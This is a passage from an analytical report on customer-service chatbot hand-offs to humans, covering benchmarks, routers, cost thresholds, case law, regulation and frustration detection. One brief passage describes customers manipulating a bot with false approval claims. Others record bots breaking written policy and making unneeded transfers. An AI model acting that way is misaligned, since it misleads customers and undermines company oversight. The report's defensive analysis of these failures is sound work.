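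There were 41 cases like this, in which the bot should approve the request and the policy mentions managers only as an option after a refusal. When the customer wanted to know the reason, 31.2% of these conversations (179 of 574) ended in a hand-off, compared with 3.8% when the customer was neutral. Under the grading rules, 152 of the 179 were wrong endings. The hand-off rate also rose to 21.1% for customers worried about side effects and 14.1% for those who wanted to hear their options. An explicit threshold might not prevent these hand-offs. No document supports an answer to the customer's question, so a support check could give any attempted explanation a low score.

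A customer who gave up early led bots to make the opposite mistake. In 34 cases, the bot had to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. This customer said "never mind" after the refusal, and many bots ended the conversation there. Wrong endings rose from 0.7% with the neutral customer to 25.0% with this one.

Neither persona had much effect on whether the bot approved or refused the request correctly, so a company that grades only these decisions would miss most of the problem. The share of conversations with a wrong decision ranged from 7.7% to 11.5% across all the personas, compared with 8.3% for the neutral customer.

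Real customers may have less influence than these figures suggest. Deng and colleagues kept cases and personas that had affected the outcome in a pilot run, and they tested each model with each persona only once per case. The grades also depend on the policy, and some companies might be happy for a manager to explain what went wrong. But a separate judge that assessed whether the bot had met the customer's needs also gave these hand-offs lower marks.

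Pressure from a customer can have a similar effect. *XYEval* (2026) describes an airline customer who demands compensation for flights that landed successfully, according to the records. The bot explains this but transfers the conversation when the customer insists on a supervisor, even though it has access to the policy.

### How τ-bench grades transfers

The best-known tests of customer-service bots provide less information about hand-offs than their overall scores suggest. *τ-bench* checks only the final database and whether the bot's messages contain any facts the task requires. The transfer tool does not change the database, so the test penalises an unneeded transfer only if the bot should have changed the database or told the customer a particular fact.

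In many benchmark tasks, the bot should leave the database unchanged, for example because the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a bot that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A bot that transferred every customer immediately should pass the same tasks, since it would also leave the database unchanged.

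*τ²-Bench* added other ways to grade a task, including a check that the bot made particular tool calls, which could include a required transfer. But it grades its telephone-company tasks only on the final state of the account and the customer's phone. It plots separate results for tasks that only a person can solve. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 of the airline tasks, has a language model judge whether the bot followed the policy but does not count that judgement in the score.

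Sierra, which builds customer-service bots, develops these tests. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. By March 2026, when Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, text-based reasoning models completed about 85% of tasks in the older areas. Voice bots complete fewer, but their best result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*.

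A newer set of banking tasks, in which the bot has to find the rules in 698 documents, was much harder. Sierra reports that the best model available when the tasks were released completed 25.5% of them on the first attempt and only 9.3% on all four attempts. Even when the model was given the right documents, it completed only about 40%. All these figures measure completion of whole tasks, so they do not show how often a bot transferred a customer it could have helped or kept one it should have transferred.

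The simulated customers make mistakes too. Reviewers who checked 100 airline conversations from *τ²-Bench* found that the customer had made the task impossible in 13. Some newer tests control how the customer responds to a transfer. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice bots, can instruct the simulated caller to refuse the transfer, so the bot has to find another solution or fail.

Other researchers look at the transfer itself. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts a transfer as a failure if the bot could have completed or refused the customer's request. *SCOPE* (2026) checks whether the conversation as a whole warranted a hand-off and whether the bot's last reply connected the customer with a person. The bot passes if both answers are yes or both are no. Opening a ticket that a person will handle counts as a hand-off, but offering a phone number doesn't. A company that records both answers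 can count needed, unneeded and missed hand-offs separately.

### Intercom's trained router

A company can train a smaller model to decide when to hand off, instead of leaving the decision to the model that writes the replies. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how Intercom built such a router for its bot, Fin. All the performance figures are Intercom's own.

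The router reads the conversation and the client company's written guidelines, then chooses one of three actions:

- hand off immediately
- offer the customer a person
- let Fin continue

The language model also outputs a reason for the hand-off, such as anger or a direct request, and identifies the guideline that applies. For example, if a guideline requires people to handle questions about specific orders, a customer who asks about order 12345 goes straight to a human agent, and the log shows which guideline caused the hand-off.

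Intercom first prompted a large language model to decide when to hand off, and added fixed rules, such as one that stops Fin from offering a person twice in a row. This worked well, but it was slow and gave the team little control over the thresholds. The team then trained smaller language models on 100,000 conversations labelled by the large one, and these reached 97% accuracy. For the final router, the team trained a ModernBERT classifier, a much smaller kind of model that outputs a probability for each choice, on 4 million examples.

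On Intercom's evaluation set, the classifier chose the right action 97.4% of the time. The better-known figure of more than 98% covers only the 90% of conversations that the classifier handles in production. The rest, mostly very long or complex, go to a large language model. If both figures come from the same evaluation set, the classifier would be right at most 92% of the time on those conversations, so the fallback removes many of its errors.

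It is unclear what "right" means in these figures, because Yarullin doesn't say who labelled the final evaluation set. The large language model labelled the training data for the first smaller models. If it also labelled the evaluation set, the figures measure agreement with that model rather than whether the customer needed a person. Yarullin does report that the trained models often made better decisions than the large language model that labelled their data.

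High overall accuracy can also hide many missed hand-offs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customer messages call for a person. A router that misses 15 of them and hands off five others unnecessarily is 98% accurate, but it misses 30% of the necessary hand-offs. Intercom does not report its rate of missed hand-offs, although it says adjusting the thresholds reduced missed escalations.

The A/B test provides better evidence. Intercom compared the new router with the old prompt on live traffic and found a statistically significant rise in the resolution rate. Resolutions that customers had confirmed also rose, so the gain did not come only from customers who left without replying. The router decided half a second faster, and each resolution cost about 3% less. Yarullin does not say how much the resolution rate rose, and the test did not compare the router with an explicit threshold on answer quality.

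Fin's current product page still claims accuracy of over 98% for the router. It also describes an answer-writing model that can itself decide that a question needs a person. Either model can therefore send a customer to a human agent, so a company has to check both to find out why a hand-off happened.

### Prompt, router or explicit threshold

The three designs differ in what a company can adjust, what it can check afterwards and what it has to pay for.

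| | Prompt with a transfer tool | Trained router | Explicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Rules in plain language, but an unknown threshold | Adjustable thresholds for each choice, if the vendor exposes them | A number based on costs or an error limit |
| Auditability | The model's stated reason, which may not be the real cause | Probabilities, a reason and the guideline used | The score and the threshold, but not why the score was low |
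| Cost | No training, but the model's time for each decision | Many labelled examples and specialist staff, then cheap decisions | Hundreds or thousands of graded conversations, plus the cost of the score |

A prompt is the easiest design to start with, and it can cover situations that a confidence score misses. A company can write "transfer the customer if they mention a death in the family" in a minute, while a score for the answer's accuracy would not reflect the death. But the company can't calculate how a change in wording will affect the bot's errors. If the error rate is above a 2% limit, the company has no threshold to raise, so it has to reword the prompt and test it again. If it keeps trying until a version passes, it needs the same statistical correction as for trying many thresholds.

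Prompts are also harder to audit than thresholds because the same request can lead to different outcomes. In the original *τ-bench*, GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. A test of hand-offs should therefore run each conversation several times. With a threshold, the same score always leads to the same decision, although the score can vary if the bot drafts a different reply.

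A router makes more consistent decisions and produces a better log, but few companies have 4 million examples to train one. Most will rent one from a vendor, who can change how it works. In February 2026, Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced that Fin would follow rules against escalation more reliably, without any change to settings. A company with such a rule may have welcomed the update, but its bot could have started keeping customers it would have handed off the day before.

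A company can combine these designs. It can use the prompt or router for rules about the situation, such as handing off angry customers or reserved topics, and an explicit threshold to decide whether each draft is good enough to send. The threshold check should run in ordinary code after the model writes its draft, so that the model can add hand-offs but cannot send a draft that scores too low.

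## Cases that go to a person whatever the score

A threshold only holds back drafts that score too low. Many companies also require some conversations to go to a person and some actions to wait for a person's approval, even if the bot's score is 0.99.

Fixed hand-off rules are useful partly because the confidence score may not measure what matters. A customer who writes "I want to speak to someone" has not asked a question that the bot could get right or wrong. A wrong answer can also receive a high score, for example when the bot quotes an out-of-date help page. And some harms are too rare to estimate from a realistic number of graded answers.

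The cost rule does not support a mandatory hand-off on topics where the bot is right more often than people are, however expensive a mistake is. A company that requires one anyway needs a reason other than accuracy. Human errors may cost less, because a person can question the customer, inspect a document or stop when something looks odd. The law may also require a person. If neither reason applies, a mandatory hand-off only sends more cases to people.

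### The usual rules

An explicit request for a person is the easiest case to detect if the chat window always shows a button for it. Typed requests need a classifier, because keyword matching would miss "can someone ring me?" and wrongly flag "my estate agent needs a receipt". A missed request leaves the customer stuck with the bot, while a false alarm causes only an unneeded hand-off, which the bot can avoid by asking the customer to confirm when the message is ambiguous.

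Reports of danger, such as a smell of gas or an overheating battery, are rare, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages describe a danger. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. At $6 per hand-off, the false alarms cost about $12,000, or $126 for each danger caught, which is little compared with the harm of an injury. The bot should also give emergency instructions immediately, because the customer may have to wait for a human agent.

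Fraud is harder to detect from the conversation, since a fraudster can write an ordinary request. Account records are more informative, and might show a new device, several failed identity checks or a delivery address that changed an hour before a refund request. A missed case can cost the full value of the account, while a false alarm blocks an honest customer from their own money. The bot should freeze the action and pass the case to staff trained in fraud, because a fraudster may want a transfer to an ordinary agent who can be talked into completing it.

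Complaints often do not contain the word "complaint". Spain's customer-service law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) treats any statement that a product or service was defective as a complaint, whatever the company calls it internally. "The boots arrived torn" would qualify, although a keyword search would miss it. Legal threats are easier to find by searching for words such as "lawyer" and "court". If the bot misses one, it may admit fault or promise compensation without authority. A false alarm about a customer who uses "sue" loosely only leads to an unnecessary hand-off.

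The safest way to identify vulnerable customers is by what they say about themselves. The Spanish law's accessibility rules require a company to presume that a customer is vulnerable once the customer makes this known, so a bot should not ask for proof. Guessing from age, spelling or tone would produce many mistakes and could involve sensitive personal data. A missed case may leave someone unable to use the service, but a forced transfer can also be unwelcome, for example to a deaf customer who prefers text. The Spanish law lets vulnerable customers choose the format of communication, which suggests that a bot should offer them a transfer to a person and let them decline.

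The software can identify irreversible or large transactions without interpreting the customer's words, because the bot's request to the account system includes the type of action and the amount. If the rule misses a case, the company may be unable to recover the money or restore a deleted account. A false alarm delays a legitimate transaction while someone checks it.

### Approving an action without taking over the conversation

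Some risky transactions need a person's approval but not a full hand-off. For example, the bot can prepare a refund and keep talking to the customer while a human agent approves or rejects it.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a standard way for software to request such help. It has three main triggers:

- The confidence score of the next action is below a threshold.
- The action is on a list of irreversible actions that need approval.
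- The software is stuck in a loop or has used too many steps.

The software asks a person for guidance when its confidence score is low, but before a listed action it stops until a person answers yes or no, whatever the score. In the paper's example, a bot repairing a simulated online service asks an engineer which of two files to change because its score is below 0.8. It later asks for permission to restart the servers because restarts are on the list. Liang and colleagues demonstrate the design on this one scenario and report no error rates, so the paper does not show how many bad actions an approval step would stop.

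That depends largely on how carefully people check. If the bot is wrong about 2% of refunds and a wrong refund costs its full amount, a check that costs $1 and catches every error pays for itself above $50. If the approver catches only half the errors, the break-even amount is $100. In general, approval is worth its cost when

- amount × bot's error rate × share of errors caught > cost of the check

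Approvers who see only the bot's summary will probably repeat its mistakes, so they need to see the original payment and the relevant policy. Each approval should cover one exact action, and the software should require a new approval if the bot later changes the amount or the recipient. The limit should also apply to each customer's total over a period, because otherwise a $100 limit would allow three $99 refunds in a row.

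A company can use the same process for replies. The blog post *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, by Unless, which sells customer-service bots, describes a bot that drafts a response when it can't resolve a case. An employee then approves or edits the draft and sends it.

### Why the rules belong in code

A designer could write "never refund more than $100 without approval" in the prompt, but the model may not always comply. Most of the models that Deng and colleagues tested broke a written policy in at least one case. If a model followed the rule 99% of the time and handled 2,000 refunds over $100 a year, about 20 would go out without approval.

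Customers can also influence a model through what they type, because the model may treat a claim such as "Your manager has already approved this" as true. The claim makes no difference if the refund tool rejects any amount above $100 unless it finds an approval in the company's records. The tool also applies the same limit after the company switches to another model.

Code cannot make rules that depend on meaning fully reliable, because a classifier still has to recognise a gas leak or a legal threat, and it will miss some. But the company can write the code so that every conversation the classifier flags goes to a person, whatever the language model outputs. The code can also hand off the conversation by default if the classifier fails to respond.

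When a message arrives, the software should check it for requests for a person, danger and legal threats before the bot drafts a reply. It should check amounts and irreversible actions when the bot tries to use a tool. The confidence threshold applies only to cases that these checks don't send to a person.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a widely cited small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the limits of both thresholds and hand-offs. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's bot said that reduced bereavement fares were available, and wrongly added that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

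The bot's reply linked to a page that contradicted it, which said the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of CA$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but the airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the bot had told Moffatt.

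The tribunal rejected that argument and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the bot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

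A confidence threshold might not have prevented this. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether it had a confidence score. If the bot matched messages to intents, "bereavement fares" was probably an easy match, and the error was in the prepared reply. If a language model wrote the answer from an outdated page, checking the answer against that page would have approved it. Checking it against the linked page could have caught the contradiction, but only if the system had retrieved that page.

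A hand-off might not have helped Moffatt. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and according to Moffatt, a representative quoted a fare of about $380 for each flight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after travel. A rule that sends bereaved customers to a person would have prevented the loss only if that person had explained the deadline or seen what the bot had written.

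### European law in force

The EU has no general right to a human agent, but its current Consumer Rights Directive requires companies that sell at a distance to give their telephone number and email address before the sale (EUR-Lex, 2022). The directive also requires every means of communication a company provides to let customers contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted an earlier version of this duty in a case against Amazon. According to its press release, *An e-commerce platform such as Amazon is not obliged in all cases* (2019), a company did not have to set up a telephone line if it offered another direct and efficient channel, such as instant messaging or a call-back. National courts had to judge whether a channel was good enough. The older directive required a telephone number only "where available", and the present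 text has dropped those words, so companies can no longer rely on that part of the ruling. The old wording still appears in the advice from Unless.

The press release does not mention bots. A bot that solves the problem in a minute could well count as efficient, but one that repeats the same reply and offers no other route probably would not. The other route must also allow quick contact, which an email address that nobody monitors would not.

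Financial services have a more specific rule. A directive adopted in 2023, in the Council of the European Union's text, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a company uses online tools to explain a financial contract at a distance. The right applies before the contract is made and, "in justified cases", afterwards, which could include a renewal or a customer in serious difficulty. The directive's introduction mentions chatbots and says the help should be free and available during business hours.

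Countries had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) reports that Ireland has put them into national law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bot that rejects an insurance claim or refuses credit may well be making such a decision. Giving opening hours involves no such decision, and refusing a $20 refund is unlikely to be significant enough. The law allows these decisions if a contract requires them, another law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must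 still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 if the employee who reviews it approves everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company that relies on human approval to meet its legal duties should therefore give approvers enough time, information and authority to disagree with the bot.

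### Spain's three-minute rule

Spanish law goes much further than the general EU rules and prohibits companies from offering customer service only through bots. Customers can ask for a person at any point in a telephone or electronic conversation, including at the start. The person must answer in real time, and a dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor.

The law covers basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport. It also covers other consumer businesses that have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Separate rules take precedence for banks and telephone companies. A telephone company may start with a bot but must eventually provide personal service.

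The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies twelve months to adapt. The consultancy Management Solutions says companies must adapt before 28 December 2026, so as of October 2026 the law is in force but the adaptation period has not ended.

Companies have to ensure that 95% of requests for a person are answered, "on average", in under three minutes. It is unclear how the average and the percentage combine. In the earlier example of eight human agents and 60 hand-offs an hour, the average wait of 1.1 minutes is within the limit, but the Erlang C model also implies that 13% of customers wait longer than three minutes. If the rule means that 95% of customers must get an answer within three minutes, this team does not comply. A ninth human agent would cut the share of long waits to about 4%.

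The wait is measured from when the customer asks, so the company has to record both that time and when a person answers. The company bears the burden of proving compliance. Every year, or every two years for some smaller companies, it also has to hire an accredited auditor to check that its measurements are within 5% of the true values.

Other duties apply even if the customer never asks for a person. For example, if a customer writes "I was charged twice", the company must by law answer within five days, the limit for billing queries and complaints. The complaint still stands if a bot gives a plausible but wrong answer and closes the conversation.

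### US law and pending proposals

In the United States, laws that require companies to provide a person tend to cover particular industries. The federal FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires airlines to give customers free access to live agents at all hours. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person if the automated system cannot resolve the problem. Unlike Spain's general rule, the California law allows the bot to try first.

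Senators introduced a broader federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, in 2025. It would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a human agent in the United States if they ask.

In the EU, the planned Digital Fairness Act might create a wider right to reach a person. The European Commission's review of consumer law found no such right across all industries, according to Unless. As of October 2026, the Commission had not published the proposal but had indicated that it would do so late in the year. Companies cannot yet know what the act will require, but the directive's duty of quick and efficient contact already applies.

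### Whether the bot should get one attempt first

Some customers ask for a person out of habit, even when the bot could answer their question in seconds. Transferring them immediately takes up an employee's time and lengthens the queue for people with harder problems. A company may therefore want the bot to offer one answer before transferring them.

A good experiment on this policy would randomly assign some customers to an immediate transfer and others to one attempt by the bot. Intercom's test of its router does not settle the question, because it did not test this policy separately.

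Such an experiment would need to measure a small effect, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person in their first message, and the bot solves 30 of their problems in one attempt. The company saves 30 hand-offs at $6 each, or $180. The other 70 customers each lose a minute, which costs $14 at $0.20 a minute and leaves a saving of $166. If each lost customer costs $400, that saving is cancelled when 0.6% of the 70 leave because of the delay. Measuring this effect reliably would take tens of thousands of customers.

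The experiment should count solved problems and repeat contacts rather than containment because, as Unless points out, a company can improve figures like containment by making the route to a person harder to find.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by putting the customer in the queue immediately and letting the bot offer an answer during the wait. The customer can leave the queue if the answer helps, and has lost no time if it doesn't. This approach also appears compatible with Spain's three-minute limit, provided the customer keeps their place and does not have to engage with the bot. Customers who report danger or suspected fraud should go straight to the right team, without the bot trying to solve the problem first.

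## Clarifying questions, timing and the transfer itself

A bot that is unsure about a request can answer it or hand it off, but it can also ask the customer a clarifying question first or draft a reply for a human agent to approve.

| Option | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm one intent | "Do you want to dispute a charge?" | One intent is likely but not certain |
| Offer choices | "Is this about a payment you didn't make or a fee on your bill?" | Two or three intents are likely |
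| Ask the customer to rephrase | "Could you put that another way?" | No intent is likely |
| Draft for approval | A human agent edits the bot's reply and sends it | The request is clear, but the answer is uncertain or risky |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a protocol, still a working draft, that records each edit people make to a bot's proposed replies, along with the reason. In one example, a reviewer changes the credit the bot proposed in a reply about a refund and records the reason as a goodwill adjustment. A company could use these records to tell wrong answers from replies that only needed a friendlier tone. The customer has to wait for the reviewer, so the method suits email better than live chat.

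### Two-stage fallback and reconfirmation bands

Rasa's two-stage fallback asks customers to confirm their intent and can also ask them to rephrase. With a threshold of 0.7, the fallback would start if a customer wrote "There's a fee on here I don't recognise" and no intent scored above 0.6.

1. The bot asks the customer to confirm the highest-scoring intent, for example "Do you want us to explain your bill?" If the customer says yes, the bot continues as if the score had been high.
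2. If the customer says no, the bot asks them to rephrase.
3. If the new message scores above the threshold, the bot continues. Otherwise, it asks the customer to confirm its new best guess.
4. If the customer says no again, the bot takes a final action, such as a hand-off.

By step 4, the bot has asked three questions and the customer has written four messages. The final action transfers the customer to a person only if the designers have set up a hand-off. By default, the bot apologises and resets the conversation to its state before the fallback, so the next unclear message can start the sequence again. A separate count of failed attempts that isn't cleared by the reset would prevent this.

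Cognigy's *Thresholds*, a help page from another bot-building platform, describes two cut-offs with defaults of 0.2 and 0.4. When a customer asks "Can you book a flight?", the bot goes ahead if the intent scores 0.5. At 0.3 it asks "Did you mean to book a flight?", and at 0.1 it says it isn't sure what the customer means. The bot asks for confirmation only if the designers have written a confirmation sentence for that intent. Without one, it accepts any score above 0.2 instead of 0.4.

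### When a question is worth its delay

A company can work out its own band from costs. Let p be the chance that the bot's best guess at the intent is right. As in the earlier examples, an error costs $40 and a hand-off costs $8, including human agents' mistakes. If the bot has the right intent, suppose that 5% of its answers are still wrong, which costs $2 on average. If it has the wrong intent, its answer is wrong. A question costs c dollars, and the bot answers after a "yes" and hands off after a "no". The average costs in dollars are

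- answer now: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 40
- hand off now: 8
- ask first: c + p × 2 + (1 − p) × 8

Asking is the cheapest option when p is above c/6 and below 1 − c/32.

| Cost of the question | Ask if p is between |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.02 and 0.997 |
| $1 | 0.17 and 0.97 |
| $3 | 0.50 and 0.91 |
| $6 | Never (answer if p is above 0.84, otherwise hand off) |

Half a minute of the customer's time costs $0.10 at $0.20 a minute, so if delay were the only cost, a question would be worth asking in almost every uncertain case. Irritation can cost much more. If one customer in 400 stops buying because of the question, and a lost customer costs $400, that adds an average of $1 to the cost of each question.

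Repeated questions are harder to justify because each new guess is less likely to be right. Suppose the best guess has a 60% chance of being right, the second-best has 15%, and the remaining 25% covers everything else the customer might want. If a question costs $1, confirming the best guess saves $2.60 compared with an immediate hand-off (0.60 × $6 − $1). If the customer says no, the second guess has a 37.5% chance of being right (0.15/0.40). If the customer is now more impatient and another question costs $3, asking it loses $0.75 compared with handing off. Offering both intents in a single $1 question saves $3.50, more than confirming them one at a time.

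Some tasks take many more steps even after the bot has understood the request. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* adds the cost of those steps to the threshold for the bot's chance of finishing correctly:

- hand off if p < q − H/E + (remaining steps × cost per step)/E

When human agents are right 95% of the time and a transfer costs $6, the confidence threshold is 0.80 if no steps remain. One remaining step at $1 raises it to 0.825, and five raise it to 0.925. A bot should therefore hand off a doubtful task more readily at the start, when it can still avoid most of the steps. The formula leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. It also uses the same hand-off cost at every step, although that cost may change as a customer gets angrier.

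### Monitoring for loops and frustration

Ordinary code can detect some signs of trouble at each turn by counting the bot's repeated replies, the suggestions the customer has rejected and failed tool calls. Two rejected suggestions in a row could trigger a hand-off, regardless of the next answer's confidence score.

Frustration is harder to detect because customers often express it without angry words. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on 555 real conversations with a bot that booked appointments and directed people to departments. Three experts judged whether each customer was frustrated. The GPT-4o and Llama detectors in the table are general language models given instructions and, in some tests, two examples.

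| Method | Frustrated conversations caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as insults | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 66% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | 99% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 96% | 75% |

The company behind the bot was using the keyword method at the time. Customers wrote only about three tokens per turn and often showed frustration by repeating requests, so the language models needed the whole conversation. Without examples, GPT-4o's macro F1 (its score averaged over frustrated and calm conversations) fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it saw only the last message.

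All the methods raised false alarms in long negotiations, where a customer may calmly answer "no" to one time slot after another. The language models also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which gave them little context.

As with reports of danger, most alarms will be false if frustration is rare. The reported figures imply that about a third of the test conversations contained frustration and that GPT-4o, prompted without examples, wrongly flagged 17% of the others. In a service where 50 of 1,000 customers are frustrated, it would catch 48 of them and raise about 160 false alarms. The labels are also uncertain, because the experts agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48) before they resolved their differences. The test used completed conversations, so it does not show how early the models would have raised the alarm.

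### Predicting the moment of transfer

In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a model to mark each message in a conversation as "normal" or "transferable". They collected 7,500 conversations about clothing and make-up from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Experts marked a message as transferable if it contained a request for a person, negative emotion or an unsatisfactory answer, and sometimes if it repeated an earlier message.

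The model combines the words of each message with signs of difficulty, such as rare words, an emotion score and a comparison with every earlier message. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67% on clothing and 69% on make-up. The best alternative scored 62% on each. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered the clothing score to 64%, while removing the emotion score lowered it to 66%, so repetition was more informative than emotion in this test. But the experts had marked messages partly because of repetition, so the result is not independent evidence that repetition harms customers. Liu and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that repetition increases dissatisfaction.

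A transfer one message early is less serious than one that never happens, so they devised a score that gives partial credit. For a predicted transfer d messages away from the nearest right moment, it is

- exp(−d² / (2T² × (1 + λ))) if the transfer is early
- exp(−d² / (2T² × (1 − λ))) if it is late

T sets the tolerance in messages, and λ, between −1 and 1, sets how much more heavily a late transfer is penalized than an early one. With T = 1 and λ = 0, a transfer one message early or late scores 0.61. With λ = 0.5, it scores 0.72 if early and 0.37 if late. A company with idle staff might choose a positive λ, while one with a long queue might choose a negative λ, which penalizes early transfers more. The main results use λ = 0, which weights early and late transfers equally.

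Because the score averages over predicted transfers, it can be high even when the transfer comes late. In one example, the experts marked messages 7, 9 and 12 as transferable. Message 7 is a long, irrelevant reply from the bot, and message 12 is the customer asking "Is any human here?" The model flagged message 7. A system that flagged only message 12 would also have received full marks, even though the customer would have spent five more messages with the bot. In a live service, only the first flag matters, because the bot's part of the conversation ends there.

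Later models add information about the customer and the workload. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) predicts transfers and overall customer satisfaction together. It reports that the transfer labels help identify dissatisfied customers better than the tone of their messages alone.

*Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) estimates the customer's state from the tone of the messages so far, giving more weight to recent ones, and trains the model to avoid unneeded transfers. Adding only this training to the model from Liu and colleagues hardly changed F1, but unneeded transfers made up a smaller share of the model's mistakes. If the total number of mistakes stays about the same, the model must be missing more customers who need a person. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake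 is.

Early prediction is difficult partly because the evidence often comes late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models rate how relevant each turn in failed conversations was to the outcome. In a set of customer-support chats, only 4.7% of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, 73% of the way through. In a 20-turn chat, that is about one highly rated turn, around turn 15. These are language models' judgements made with hindsight, but they suggest that a very early alarm will often be a guess.

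Baidya and colleagues trained a small monitor using only labels for whether each conversation had failed, so nobody had to label individual turns. On the support chats, its best accuracy with a simple threshold was 81%, compared with 70% for a model that learned to predict the outcome from every partial conversation. A company can adjust a single setting to favour earlier or more accurate alarms without retraining the monitor. Across the five sets of conversations tested, each decision cost less than a thousandth as much as asking GPT-5.2.

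### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran a field experiment on Taobao in which human agents supervised a bot and took over when it struggled. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. All of them worked without the bot for the first two weeks. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the bot, while the other 345 continued to handle their chats themselves.

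The bot used a language model and followed Alibaba's standard procedures. It handled only standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of all chats in the study. Supervisors handled their remaining chats themselves and could watch the bot's chats on a separate screen.

Two algorithms also monitored every chat the bot handled. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions. The other tracked whether the customer's request had changed or moved outside the issues the bot could handle. If either detected a high risk of failure, the system transferred control to the supervisor, who had to finish the chat. Supervisors could also take over without an alarm. The paper's appendix describes the algorithms but omits their thresholds and false-alarm rates.

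On chats eligible for the bot, customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale relative to ratings for workers without it, and the chats were about 15% shorter. The rate of repeat contacts about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly in the main analysis, but rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour analysis.

Ratings for supervisors' other chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points. Supervisors switched away from these chats less often, perhaps because the bot had taken over some of their work. Across all chats, the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

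Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the bot's chats with similar chats that people handled from the start. They report changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the table also gives the exact conversion.

| How the chat ended | Share of the bot's chats | Duration as reported | Duration converted | Repeat contacts, in percentage points | Rating |
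|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off after a technical alarm | 44.1% | +19% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Hand-off after a frustration alarm | 8.6% | +41% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over without an alarm | 12.3% | +10% | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No hand-off | 35.0% | −65% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Customers handed off after a technical alarm ended up about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, though their chats took longer. Hand-offs after frustration went much worse, and tended to come later in the chat than technical alarms and supervisors' own interventions. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters because people can still repair the conversation.

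The experiment does not prove this explanation. Alibaba assigned workers at random, which makes the 0.41-point fall strong evidence about the system as a whole, but it did not randomly assign chats to a type of hand-off. The researchers matched chats on the issue, the customer's history, the worker's record and the tone and urgency of the first message, but could not match them on how the conversation then developed. A frustration alarm selects customers who became frustrated, while many of the matched customers, who started in a similar mood, probably never did. Chats handed off after an alarm would therefore look worse than the matched chats even if the timing of the hand-off made no difference.

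The ratings are also weaker evidence than the number of chats suggests, because only 446 chats in the frustration comparison and 418 in the comparison for supervisors' own interventions had ratings. The two falls in ratings, 0.93 and 0.52 points, differ by 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.26 if the estimates are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in repeat contacts, about 9 percentage points, is much less likely to be due to chance.

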